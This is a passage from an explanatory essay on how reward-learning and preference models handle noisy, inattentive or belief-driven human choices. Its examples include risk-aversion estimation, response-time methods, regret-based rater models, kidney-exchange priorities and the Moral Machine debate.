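
where a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. (At ω = 1, the function is the logarithm of m.) Anyone with ω below 0.19 prefers the gamble, and anyone with a higher ω prefers the $5. Putting these utilities into the logit formula with β = 1 gives the following probabilities.

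| Risk aversion ω | Better option for this person | Predicted chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gamble | 87% |
| 0.19 | About equal | 50% |
| 0.75 | $5 | 22% |
| 2 | $5 | 33% |
| 5 | $5 | 44% |

When ω is above 0.75, the model predicts that more cautious people will gamble more often. As ω rises, the utilities of both options move closer to 0 under this utility function. The utility of the $5 exceeds that of the gamble by about 1.3 at ω = 0.75 but by only 0.2 at ω = 5. Since the noise stays the same size, it increasingly determines the choice.

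A researcher who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell whether ω is about 0.3 or 2. If someone takes it only 10% of the time, no value of ω fits, and the best estimate is 0.75 however cautious the person is. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with this utility function or another common one, the same reversal occurs for every pair of gambles where more cautious people prefer one and less cautious people prefer the other. The reversal also occurs with any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options, not just with logit.

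They recommend adding the noise to ω instead, as if people's caution varied from moment to moment. Under this *random parameter model*, a more cautious person is always less likely to gamble. They applied both models to an earlier experiment with 253 people. They estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with the random parameter model. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the standard model's error seems to be largest for the people who most want to avoid risk.

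The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. Theory predicts a similar reversal for patience, but the two models gave almost identical estimates of how steeply people discounted the future, at 0.27 and 0.26. A reward function that is a weighted sum of features avoids the reversal, because raising one weight always moves the gap between two options in the same direction. The reversal can arise when a parameter changes the shape of the reward function, as risk aversion does. Such a reversal also violates the condition behind Hong and colleagues' linear bound.

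### Careless answers on two lists

Several studies had found that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were only making more random errors. They tested this by giving members of the general Danish population two lists of choices.

Each list had ten rows, each offering a safe and a risky lottery decided by a coin toss. On the first list, the safe lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky one paid 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. Researchers usually measure risk aversion by counting how many times someone picks the safe lottery before switching to the risky one. The second list had slightly different payoffs, so that the same person should switch later.

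Suppose Ann and Beth both have about the average risk aversion that Andersson and colleagues estimated. On that basis, each should make 3 safe choices on the first list and 6 on the second. Ann makes no mistakes. Beth loses concentration on 20% of the rows and picks at random. On the first list, she can expect to make

3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4

safe choices, because seven rows give her a chance to pick the safe lottery by mistake and only three give her a chance to pick the risky one. On the second list, she can expect 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.8. Beth looks more cautious than Ann on the first list and less cautious on the second, although they want the same things.

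The Danish results followed this pattern. Participants solved up to 20 visual puzzles as a measure of ability. Among the 1,756 people who completed the first list, those with higher scores made fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.073). Among the 1,142 who completed the second list a year later, those with higher scores made more safe choices (0.114). The 905 people in both samples showed the same reversal (−0.120 and 0.084), so it wasn't due to a change in who took part.

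These correlations are small, but a researcher with only one of the lists would have reported a statistically significant link between ability and risk aversion, in a direction that depended on the list. When Andersson and colleagues combined the lists and let the amount of noise vary with ability, they found no significant link, but they did find that the choices of people with higher scores were less noisy.

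People with lower scores are less likely to own shares, and the right way to help them depends on why. If they dislike risk, an adviser should respect that, but if they are making mistakes, a clearer explanation of the products might leave them better off. An automated adviser that learned from the first list and assumed the same β for everyone would tend to give Beth a more cautious portfolio than Ann.

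### What quick choices reveal

All these corrections replace one assumption about noise with another. Some assumption is unavoidable if the only data are choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that without one, choice frequencies give no information about which option has the higher average utility.

In their example, someone repeatedly chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a lottery that pays 20 units with probability 1/20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain unit 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that they prefer the certain unit. But the certain unit's advantage in utility is at most 0.83, while the lottery's can be as much as 2.31, and on average the lottery is ahead by 0.05.

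Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' solution is to record how long each choice takes. People generally choose faster when one option is much better, so response times contain information about the strength of a preference. Suppose someone picks tea 60 times and coffee 40 times. Count only the choices they made within one second, then within two seconds, and so on. If tea is ahead or tied at every time limit, its average utility must be at least as high as coffee's, whatever the distribution of the noise. Formally, if p is the share of choices that went to tea, the condition is

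p × F(tea, t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(coffee, t) for every time t,

where F(tea, t) is the fraction of tea choices made within time t.

If the 40 coffee choices came from rare but intense cravings, they would have been fast, and coffee would have led among the quickest choices. If tea leads at every time limit, then strong preferences are for tea at least as often as for coffee, whatever threshold we use for "strong", and the average preference also favors tea. The analyst only needs to know that stronger preferences produce faster choices, not how many seconds correspond to a given strength.

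In the lottery example, the fastest choices are all for the lottery, but the certain unit leads once we include the slower ones. Because neither option leads throughout, the test is inconclusive. That is still better than assuming symmetry, which gives the wrong answer.

If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared. Someone who picks pizza over soup slowly and pizza over salad quickly probably prefers soup to salad, because a slower choice suggests a smaller gap in preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which percentile of the response times to compare when choices are noisy, and show that comparing averages or medians doesn't work. In the 2021 version of the article, they report "remarkable prediction accuracy" with these tools. *Time is knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2026) extends the approach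 to other things that no one can observe directly, including happiness and what people are willing to pay.

The method deals with the shape of the noise but doesn't identify mistakes. The shopper who clicks on the first item without looking does so very quickly, and under the test, that speed would count as evidence of a strong preference. Response times are also part of behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too.

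### Response times in reward learning

AI researchers have begun to use response times in reward learning, usually with a more detailed theory of how people choose. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts toward the better one at a speed that depends on the reward gap. They choose when the evidence reaches a boundary. If g is the reward gap, a is the distance to the boundary and the noise has a standard size, then

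P(better option) = σ(2·a·g)

average time = (a/g) × tanh(a·g).

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a, so a more careful person, who waits for more evidence, has a higher β. Decision times can help when choices alone can't separate β from the reward gap. The person who chooses films carelessly and medicines carefully picks the favorite 73% of the time in both cases, with a gap g of 1 and a boundary a of 0.5 for films, and a gap of 0.5 and a boundary of 1 for medicines. According to the second line, the choice between medicines takes four times as long on average (0.92 units of time against 0.23). A researcher who measures both how often the person picks the favorite and how long the choices take can solve for a and g.

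*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied a simple version of this model to systems that choose which comparisons to show people, and found that response times let the systems learn from substantially less data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extended the method to neural reward models trained on comparisons the system didn't select. Its training objective limits the effect of small errors in the response-time estimates. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, which the choice alone doesn't show.

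Two papers from May 2026 address differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model can't always infer the reward function of a new kind of user from a few examples that contain only choices, but can if the examples also contain response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates the average preference of raters who disagree, without knowing which rater gave which answer. In such a group, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones, and response times can reveal this.

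These methods assume much more than Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test does. *In-Context Reward Adaptation*, for example, places the boundary at 0.5 for everyone. A model with that boundary would infer a gap of 0.25 between the medicines, half the true value, because it would treat the person's carefulness as indifference. In practice, a rater comparing two chatbot answers may also be slow because the answers are long or the phone rang.

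### Why researchers keep the simple model

Boltzmann rationality remains attractive partly because it is easy to compute. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the options are few enough to list, the likelihood of the observed choices has no false peaks, so a standard algorithm can find the best weights. By contrast, LESS requires measuring the similarity between every pair of options, and the drift-diffusion model requires data that many existing comparison datasets lack.

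Skalse and Abate showed that the simple model is also robust to a wrong β, provided the person is Boltzmann-rational with one fixed β. Some of the model's faults don't arise in common uses. For example, when a rater compares two answers on a screen, the researcher can't accidentally list one of them twice.

A more realistic model can also do worse if it is wrong about the person. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who followed LESS and 1,200 from people who were Boltzmann-rational. Each model inferred the rewards more accurately than the other when it matched how the simulated people behaved. A researcher who doesn't know how people treat similar options may reasonably prefer the simpler model.

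Better data can sometimes substitute for a better model. Andersson and colleagues recommend using some lists in which random errors bias the estimates upward and others in which they bias them downward. They consider this only a partial solution and also advise letting the amount of noise in the model differ between people.

For habits like the commuter's, researchers can at least make the simple model less confident by lowering β. With β = 0.1, her 20 trips on the slow road favor the wrong explanation by about 7 to 1, instead of nearly 500 million to 1. Other evidence, such as her complaints about the drive, could then outweigh the trips.

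## What are people assumed to be judging when they compare two options?

The Bradley-Terry model does not specify what its scores measure. A rater who compares two clips of behavior might be judging what happened in them, how good the decisions were, or how things stood at the end, and the same choice means something different in each case.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall and the clip ends just before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip. But the scrape is the only damage in either clip, so a rater who added up the damage shown would prefer the first.

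### Three ways to score a clip

Let V(s) be the highest total reward anyone can expect from state s onward, and Q(s, a), as before, the highest they can expect if they start with action a. Leaving out discounting, three ways to score a clip are:

partial return = Σ r(t)

regret = Σ [ V(s(t)) − Q(s(t), a(t)) ]

change in expected return = Σ r(t) + V(last state) − V(first state)

Most reward learning from clips assumes that raters judge by *partial return*, the reward collected during the clip. *Regret* is the reward lost by not making the best decision at each step. *Change in expected return* is the reward in the clip plus how much the person's prospects improved or worsened. Each model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to its scores, reversing the sign of regret because less regret is better.

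Suppose a crash scores -100 and a scrape scores -1. The speeding car can no longer avoid the crash by the time its clip ends, and the other car could not have done better than a scrape.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car that scrapes the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Best total available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
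| Change in expected return | −100 | 0 |

With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that raters will prefer the car heading for the wall 73% of the time. The other two models predict that they will almost never do so.

Regret and change in expected return always agree when every action has a certain outcome, but they can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it pays 0. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the best decision is to decline. A clip of someone gambling and winning has a partial return of 9 and a change in expected return of 9, so models based on either measure rank it above a clip of someone declining. But gambling has a regret of 0.5 and declining has a regret of 0, so a rater who judges by regret would prefer the clip of someone declining, because gambling was a bad decision that turned out well.

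### What each kind of judgment reveals

The gamble also shows why a researcher might want raters to judge by regret. Raters who judge by partial return and make no errors rank winning above declining and declining above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 11, even though the gamble would then be worth taking, so a machine can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. If the prize were 11, raters who judge by regret would switch from favoring the clips of declining to favoring the clips of gambling.

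Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret always determine which policies are best. Comparisons made by partial return don't, partly for a reason that matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every move, and all the clips are three moves long. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises each clip's total by 6, so no comparison changes. But the van now gets a reward of +1 per move, so a machine trained on that reward would get the most by driving around forever without delivering anything.

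To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a game about such a van. On a 10-by-10 grid, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks lost $1. Players then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing players who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate every clip's score under each model.

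Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. It gave the options people chose a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favor the clip that left the van better placed. This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but the improvement in prediction is small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. Because the game involved no luck, the results equally support the idea that people judge the change in expected return rather than regret.

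The researchers then learned rewards from these preferences and tested how well a van would drive by following them. With roughly 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often than partial return. The partial return results relied on a second batch of comparisons, with some clips that ended early, which the researchers had collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, the rewards learned with partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

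### When the learner assumes the wrong model

If people judge by something like regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for a number for each step such that the sums explain the raters' choices. If the raters judge by regret, the numbers that fit are

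A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. The algorithm learns it and treats it as a reward. In the example with the wall, scraping the car gets a learned reward of 0 because nothing better was possible. Steering toward the wall gets −100, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

A machine that maximizes these numbers still chooses the best actions, since only those carry no penalty. It may even learn faster, because each mistake lowers its reward immediately. The optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. So it has the same weakness as the rewards learned from the two borrowers, which were reliable only while the loan terms stayed the same. Even if better brakes let the car stop in time, the learned reward still wouldn't penalize the scrape.

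Small errors in the learned numbers can cause another problem. If an error makes the numbers along a route that ends where it began add up to slightly more than 0, a machine that treats them as rewards will go around that loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the machine will try to end the task, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared such machines with ones that took the action with the highest learned number. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, the highest loop total predicted which machine did better. Adding steps worth 0 after the end of a task reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that it is safe to keep assuming partial return.

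### What raters believe about the agent

Regret compares each decision with the best one, assuming that the agent will act perfectly afterwards, but raters may not believe that it will. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives may therefore teach it to take the cliff road.

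Their model keeps the regret formula but calculates Q and V for the policy the rater imagines the agent will follow. The ideal belief is then whichever one leads to the best policy that training on those clips can produce, though that policy may be far from perfect. Under strict assumptions, including that raters make no random errors, a belief that misjudges an action's value by δ reduces the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 reduces it by at most 10.

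In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, results were usually best when the simulated raters had accurate beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When it never did, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, while those who thought half its moves were random produced 3.5. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this did better than those who assumed it moved perfectly (−7.4 against −8.5). But when 10% of its moves were random, raters who assumed it moved perfectly did better than those who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

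Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs affect real raters. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars obeyed the law, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analyzed 46 from each group.

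People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious one, by 31 percentage points. This is modest evidence, since neither group differed significantly from the control group and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The researchers assigned people to the videos at random, so there is no reason to think that one group started out caring more about safety, but a system that ignored beliefs would conclude that the group that saw the crash did.

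Another model, from *SP3O* (2026), lies between partial return and regret. It takes the future into account but requires raters to understand only how the policy they are evaluating behaves, which they may be able to work out from the clips.

### What raters notice

Raters can also miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent chatbot answer with a subtle error may split raters evenly against a correct one, and a Bradley-Terry model would conclude that the two are about equally good. Xing's model is

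log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B).

β measures how much of the difference the rater notices, and η is a bias unrelated to reward, such as favoring the first position in the online store. Both can vary between comparisons.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority of raters is right about each pair. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A is written in technical language that raters struggle to follow, so it wins only 60 of its 100 comparisons with each of the others. B and C are easy to compare, and B wins 88 times out of 100. That gives A 120 wins and B 128 (40 against A and 88 against C). When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it scores B at about 1.1, A at 1.0 and C at 0.

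More data of the same kind won't correct this. Xing proves that if attention and η can vary freely, any set of rewards is compatible with any set of choices. Even when researchers know how attentive raters are, halving β roughly quadruples the number of comparisons they need to tell which option is better.

Some of these distortions can be detected. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C must equal those for A over C. In the example, the first two add up to 2.4, but the third is 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore can't explain the votes exactly, though the misfit is tiny. Xing acknowledges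 that it may come from pooling votes across people and prompts, so it doesn't show that attention is responsible.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

When a model doesn't match how people judge, researchers usually improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people judge to fit the models. They used the delivery game again and compared each intervention with a control group.

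In one experiment, raters saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it but were not told to use the numbers. This was only a proof of concept, because someone who can calculate those numbers already knows the reward function and doesn't need raters.

In a more practical experiment, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two scores and choose by it. Participants practiced with feedback and were told what to ignore. Those learning partial return, for example, were told not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to do well later. Participants then compared 50 pairs without further help. In another version, the researchers taught people with the delivery van and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards.

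The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups read a question meant to encourage partial return ("Which path has better immediate outcomes?") or regret ("Which path reflects better decision-making?"). A final version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return would differ. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

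The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each model when the researchers removed its noise term.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
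| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

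Displaying the scores and training within the same game worked for both models. Training in partial return also carried over to the spaceship, but training in regret had no effect there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Those participants found it harder to focus than the ones who learned partial return, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, close to "very easy". The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that people already judge largely by regret, so training had less to add.

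In the game without tunnels, rewording the question significantly shifted choices only toward partial return. With tunnels, the question meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return instead made their choices significantly more likely under the regret model, by a measure that allows for noise. This shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a question's wording.

When people's answers matched a model more closely, the rewards learned from those answers were usually better. But people trained to judge by partial return followed that rule well, and the rewards learned from their answers still often led to poor driving. The clips in that experiment came from random moves, and too few of them ended early to show whether finishing was good or bad. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results.

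The large effects are convincing, but the smaller ones need replication. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the researchers tested significance as if each person's answers, up to 50 of them, were independent. They also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining members of the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

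### Does the training leave people's values alone?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their values without trying to change the values themselves. Their experiments couldn't really test whether the values stayed the same, because participants got them from the rules of the game, which set what a coin was worth, rather than bringing their own.

There is still a good argument for the claim. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained in partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. The lower score isn't good evidence that the training made people misreport what they wanted, because they were answering a narrower question. Someone who prefers the scraped car can still truthfully report that it lost more during the clip, and an algorithm that can predict what happens when a car hits a wall can infer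 the preference from there. For this to work, the algorithm has to interpret the answer as a response to the narrower question.

The claim is harder to defend outside a game. A rater who watches a robot care for a patient has no list of rewards to add up. They would have to come up with a value for each moment as they answered, and the pricing experiments suggest that values made up this way can depend on an irrelevant number the person has just seen. Some things people care about, such as whether the robot kept a promise it made an hour earlier, may not divide into moments. A rater trained to score only what happens in the clip would stop reporting that concern, and the model would fit better because the training had removed evidence against it.

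A good fit after people have been trained is weaker evidence for a model than a good fit before training. Researchers could check by showing the resulting behavior to untrained people and asking whether they want that behavior.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of answers, each based on a different way of judging. People judging outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing, while people judging decisions would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Researchers could also keep some answers to the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" to see what the trained raters had stopped reporting.

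## What happens to values that the researcher's features and options leave out?

Suppose a hospital wants to learn how people would prioritize patients for a transplant. A rater sees pairs of patients, one younger than the other, and exactly one patient in each pair has dependents. The rater always picks the patient with dependents and doesn't care about age. In this sample, the younger patient has the dependents in 80% of pairs. If the researcher gives a Bradley-Terry model only the patients' ages, the best fit satisfies

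P(younger patient chosen) = σ(w) = 0.8,

so the weight w on being younger is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A rater who doesn't care about age now appears to have a strong preference for youth.

The size of this weight depends on which patients were in the sample. If the younger patient had the dependents in 95% of pairs, the weight would be 2.94. At 50% it would be 0, and the rater would seem to choose at random. An omitted feature can therefore appear either as a false value or as noise.

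As with the cold drinks in Steinhardt's essay, a larger sample from the same hospital wouldn't fix the problem. In a hospital where the younger patient has the dependents in only 30% of pairs, a system that favors the younger patient would go against the rater 70% of the time. Recording dependents would explain every choice and leave nothing for age to explain, but the researcher would first have to know that dependents matter.

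### Choosing features for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own are willing but medically incompatible. Algorithms look for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and four colleagues proposed breaking these ties with weights learned from the public. In the US national exchange, a committee set the priorities.

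To choose the features for *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), researchers asked 100 people which characteristics of patients morally ought to count. The three most popular kinds of answer were age, health behavior under a person's control, and other aspects of health. The researchers then described each patient as 30 or 70 years old, as having had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and as having either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 people compared the eight possible patients in pairs.

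The fitted Bradley-Terry scores run from 1 for the young, healthy light drinker to 0.003 for the patient with all the opposite traits. The young heavy drinker without cancer scores 0.103, and the old light drinker without cancer scores 0.070. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker 60% of the time (0.103/(0.103 + 0.070)).

Asking an open question first was a good idea because it let the public suggest features that the researchers might not have thought of. But the three features the researchers kept can stand in for others. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about the same kind of decision. Eight of them used age as a proxy for how long a patient would live with the new kidney. Twelve saw a reason to count dependents,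 which weren't among the three features. Someone who assumed that a 30-year-old probably had children at home would have favored the younger patient for that reason, but the choice would have appeared in the model as an effect of age.

Drinking is also ambiguous because people can count it against a patient for different reasons. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed treated a patient's habits as a sign of how well the patient would look after the kidney. Others thought patients who had ignored warnings bore some responsibility for their illness. Either reason can produce the same weight on drinking, but the two lead to different judgments about a patient who drank heavily for years and has since stopped for good.

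### What the interviews revealed

Keswani and colleagues asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing the rules for kidney allocation. After discussing which features should count, participants compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Each patient had six features: expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

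In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependent and would gain 20. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another chose A after imagining that the dependent was a child, who would be nearly grown in 10 years. A third thought the advantages canceled out and chose A because A had waited longer. A survey would record the last two answers identically, despite the different reasons.

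Most models of such choices are linear (weighted sums of features), so each additional dependent counts the same. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't work this way. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.

Suppose someone values a patient having any dependents at 2 and is otherwise indifferent. With β = 1, they pick a patient with one or two dependents over a patient with none 88% of the time, and are evenly split between one and two. A linear model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons gives each dependent a weight of about 0.9. It then predicts that the person will favor two dependents over one 71% of the time and four over one 94% of the time, although the person is indifferent in both cases.

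Some features also mattered only in combination with others. Two participants counted child dependents only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. One gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Several ignored differences they considered small. Four counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years, because the interviewers had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis.

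A researcher who knows about such a rule can add a feature for it, such as "has any dependents". A more flexible model may also learn the rule without an added feature. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of flexible model on each person's answers to a similar kidney survey. The models predicted 89% to 92% of that person's remaining choices. This is a good reason to keep modeling these judgments, but it is weaker evidence that the models can predict judgments about patients who differ in ways the survey never mentioned.

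The interviews have limits too, since 20 people making three comparisons each are too few to show how common any rule is, and people's explanations may not match how they decided. Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One said working hours shouldn't count, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their answers.

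### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change such answers. They invited participants to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize them. In the larger of two studies, each of these six pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people gave enough answers to analyze.

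On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86%, 86% and 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time they saw each of the six pairs.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has about a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers on two random occasions. A survey that asks each question once would record whichever answer the person gave that time.

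Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they were rushing. On the controversial pairs, the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones. People were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as Boltzmann rationality predicts (the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.43).

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. To find out how much disagreement came from having so few answers per session, they repeated this with a simulated person who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Models trained on the simulated person's answers agreed on 89% of pairs.

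Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people use different decision rules on different days. That may be true, but the simulated person made no random errors. Someone with perfectly stable values who made ordinary random errors would also have scored below 89%.

Missing features could produce some of that noise. The description "one dependent" could mean a toddler or a grown son, and Keswani and colleagues point out that people who fill such gaps differently on different days will give inconsistent answers. A Boltzmann model would treat that inconsistency as carelessness and lower β, even if the person's views about toddlers and grown sons never changed.

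Indifference is another possible cause. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their mind. The interface that Sheraz and colleagues describe included a prototype "Flip a coin" button, but the survey didn't use it, so everyone had to choose a patient.

### An option the Moral Machine left out

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. Each question offered two possible accidents. From 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people, the researchers estimated how much nine characteristics mattered. People strongly favored saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save women, fit people and people of high social status.

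Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that some of these preferences came from the options offered, because none let people say that the car should ignore a characteristic. They tested this on 2,352 people in the US and the UK. One group chose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

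When people could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the first group's answers would give a reward gap of about 2 in favor of women, which would suggest that people cared a good deal about the victims' sex. Most of them probably had only a slight leaning, which decided their answer because the question gave them no other basis for choosing.

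Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the wording made the third option more attractive, because the first two mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described equal treatment just as accurately.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study with 843 people, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. When 993 people in a third study were asked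 which car they would prefer to allow, 89.9% chose one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, over one that also considered personal characteristics.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each characteristic and set how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender and fitness, which had mattered only weakly in the main experiment. For age, most people still favored the young. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favored the powerful in their decisions but equal treatment on the sliders.

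The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but their starting positions may have influenced the answers. Each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the decisions they had just made. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and the results looked similar when the researchers counted only sliders that people had moved. But someone can move a slider and still leave it too close to where it started, just as the students' prices stayed close to their social security numbers.

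The two teams now seem to agree about gender, fitness and status, and both found that people want to save more lives. They disagree mainly about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted young and old treated equally. Either team's result could be an artifact of its method. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may have no single settled view for either method to find.

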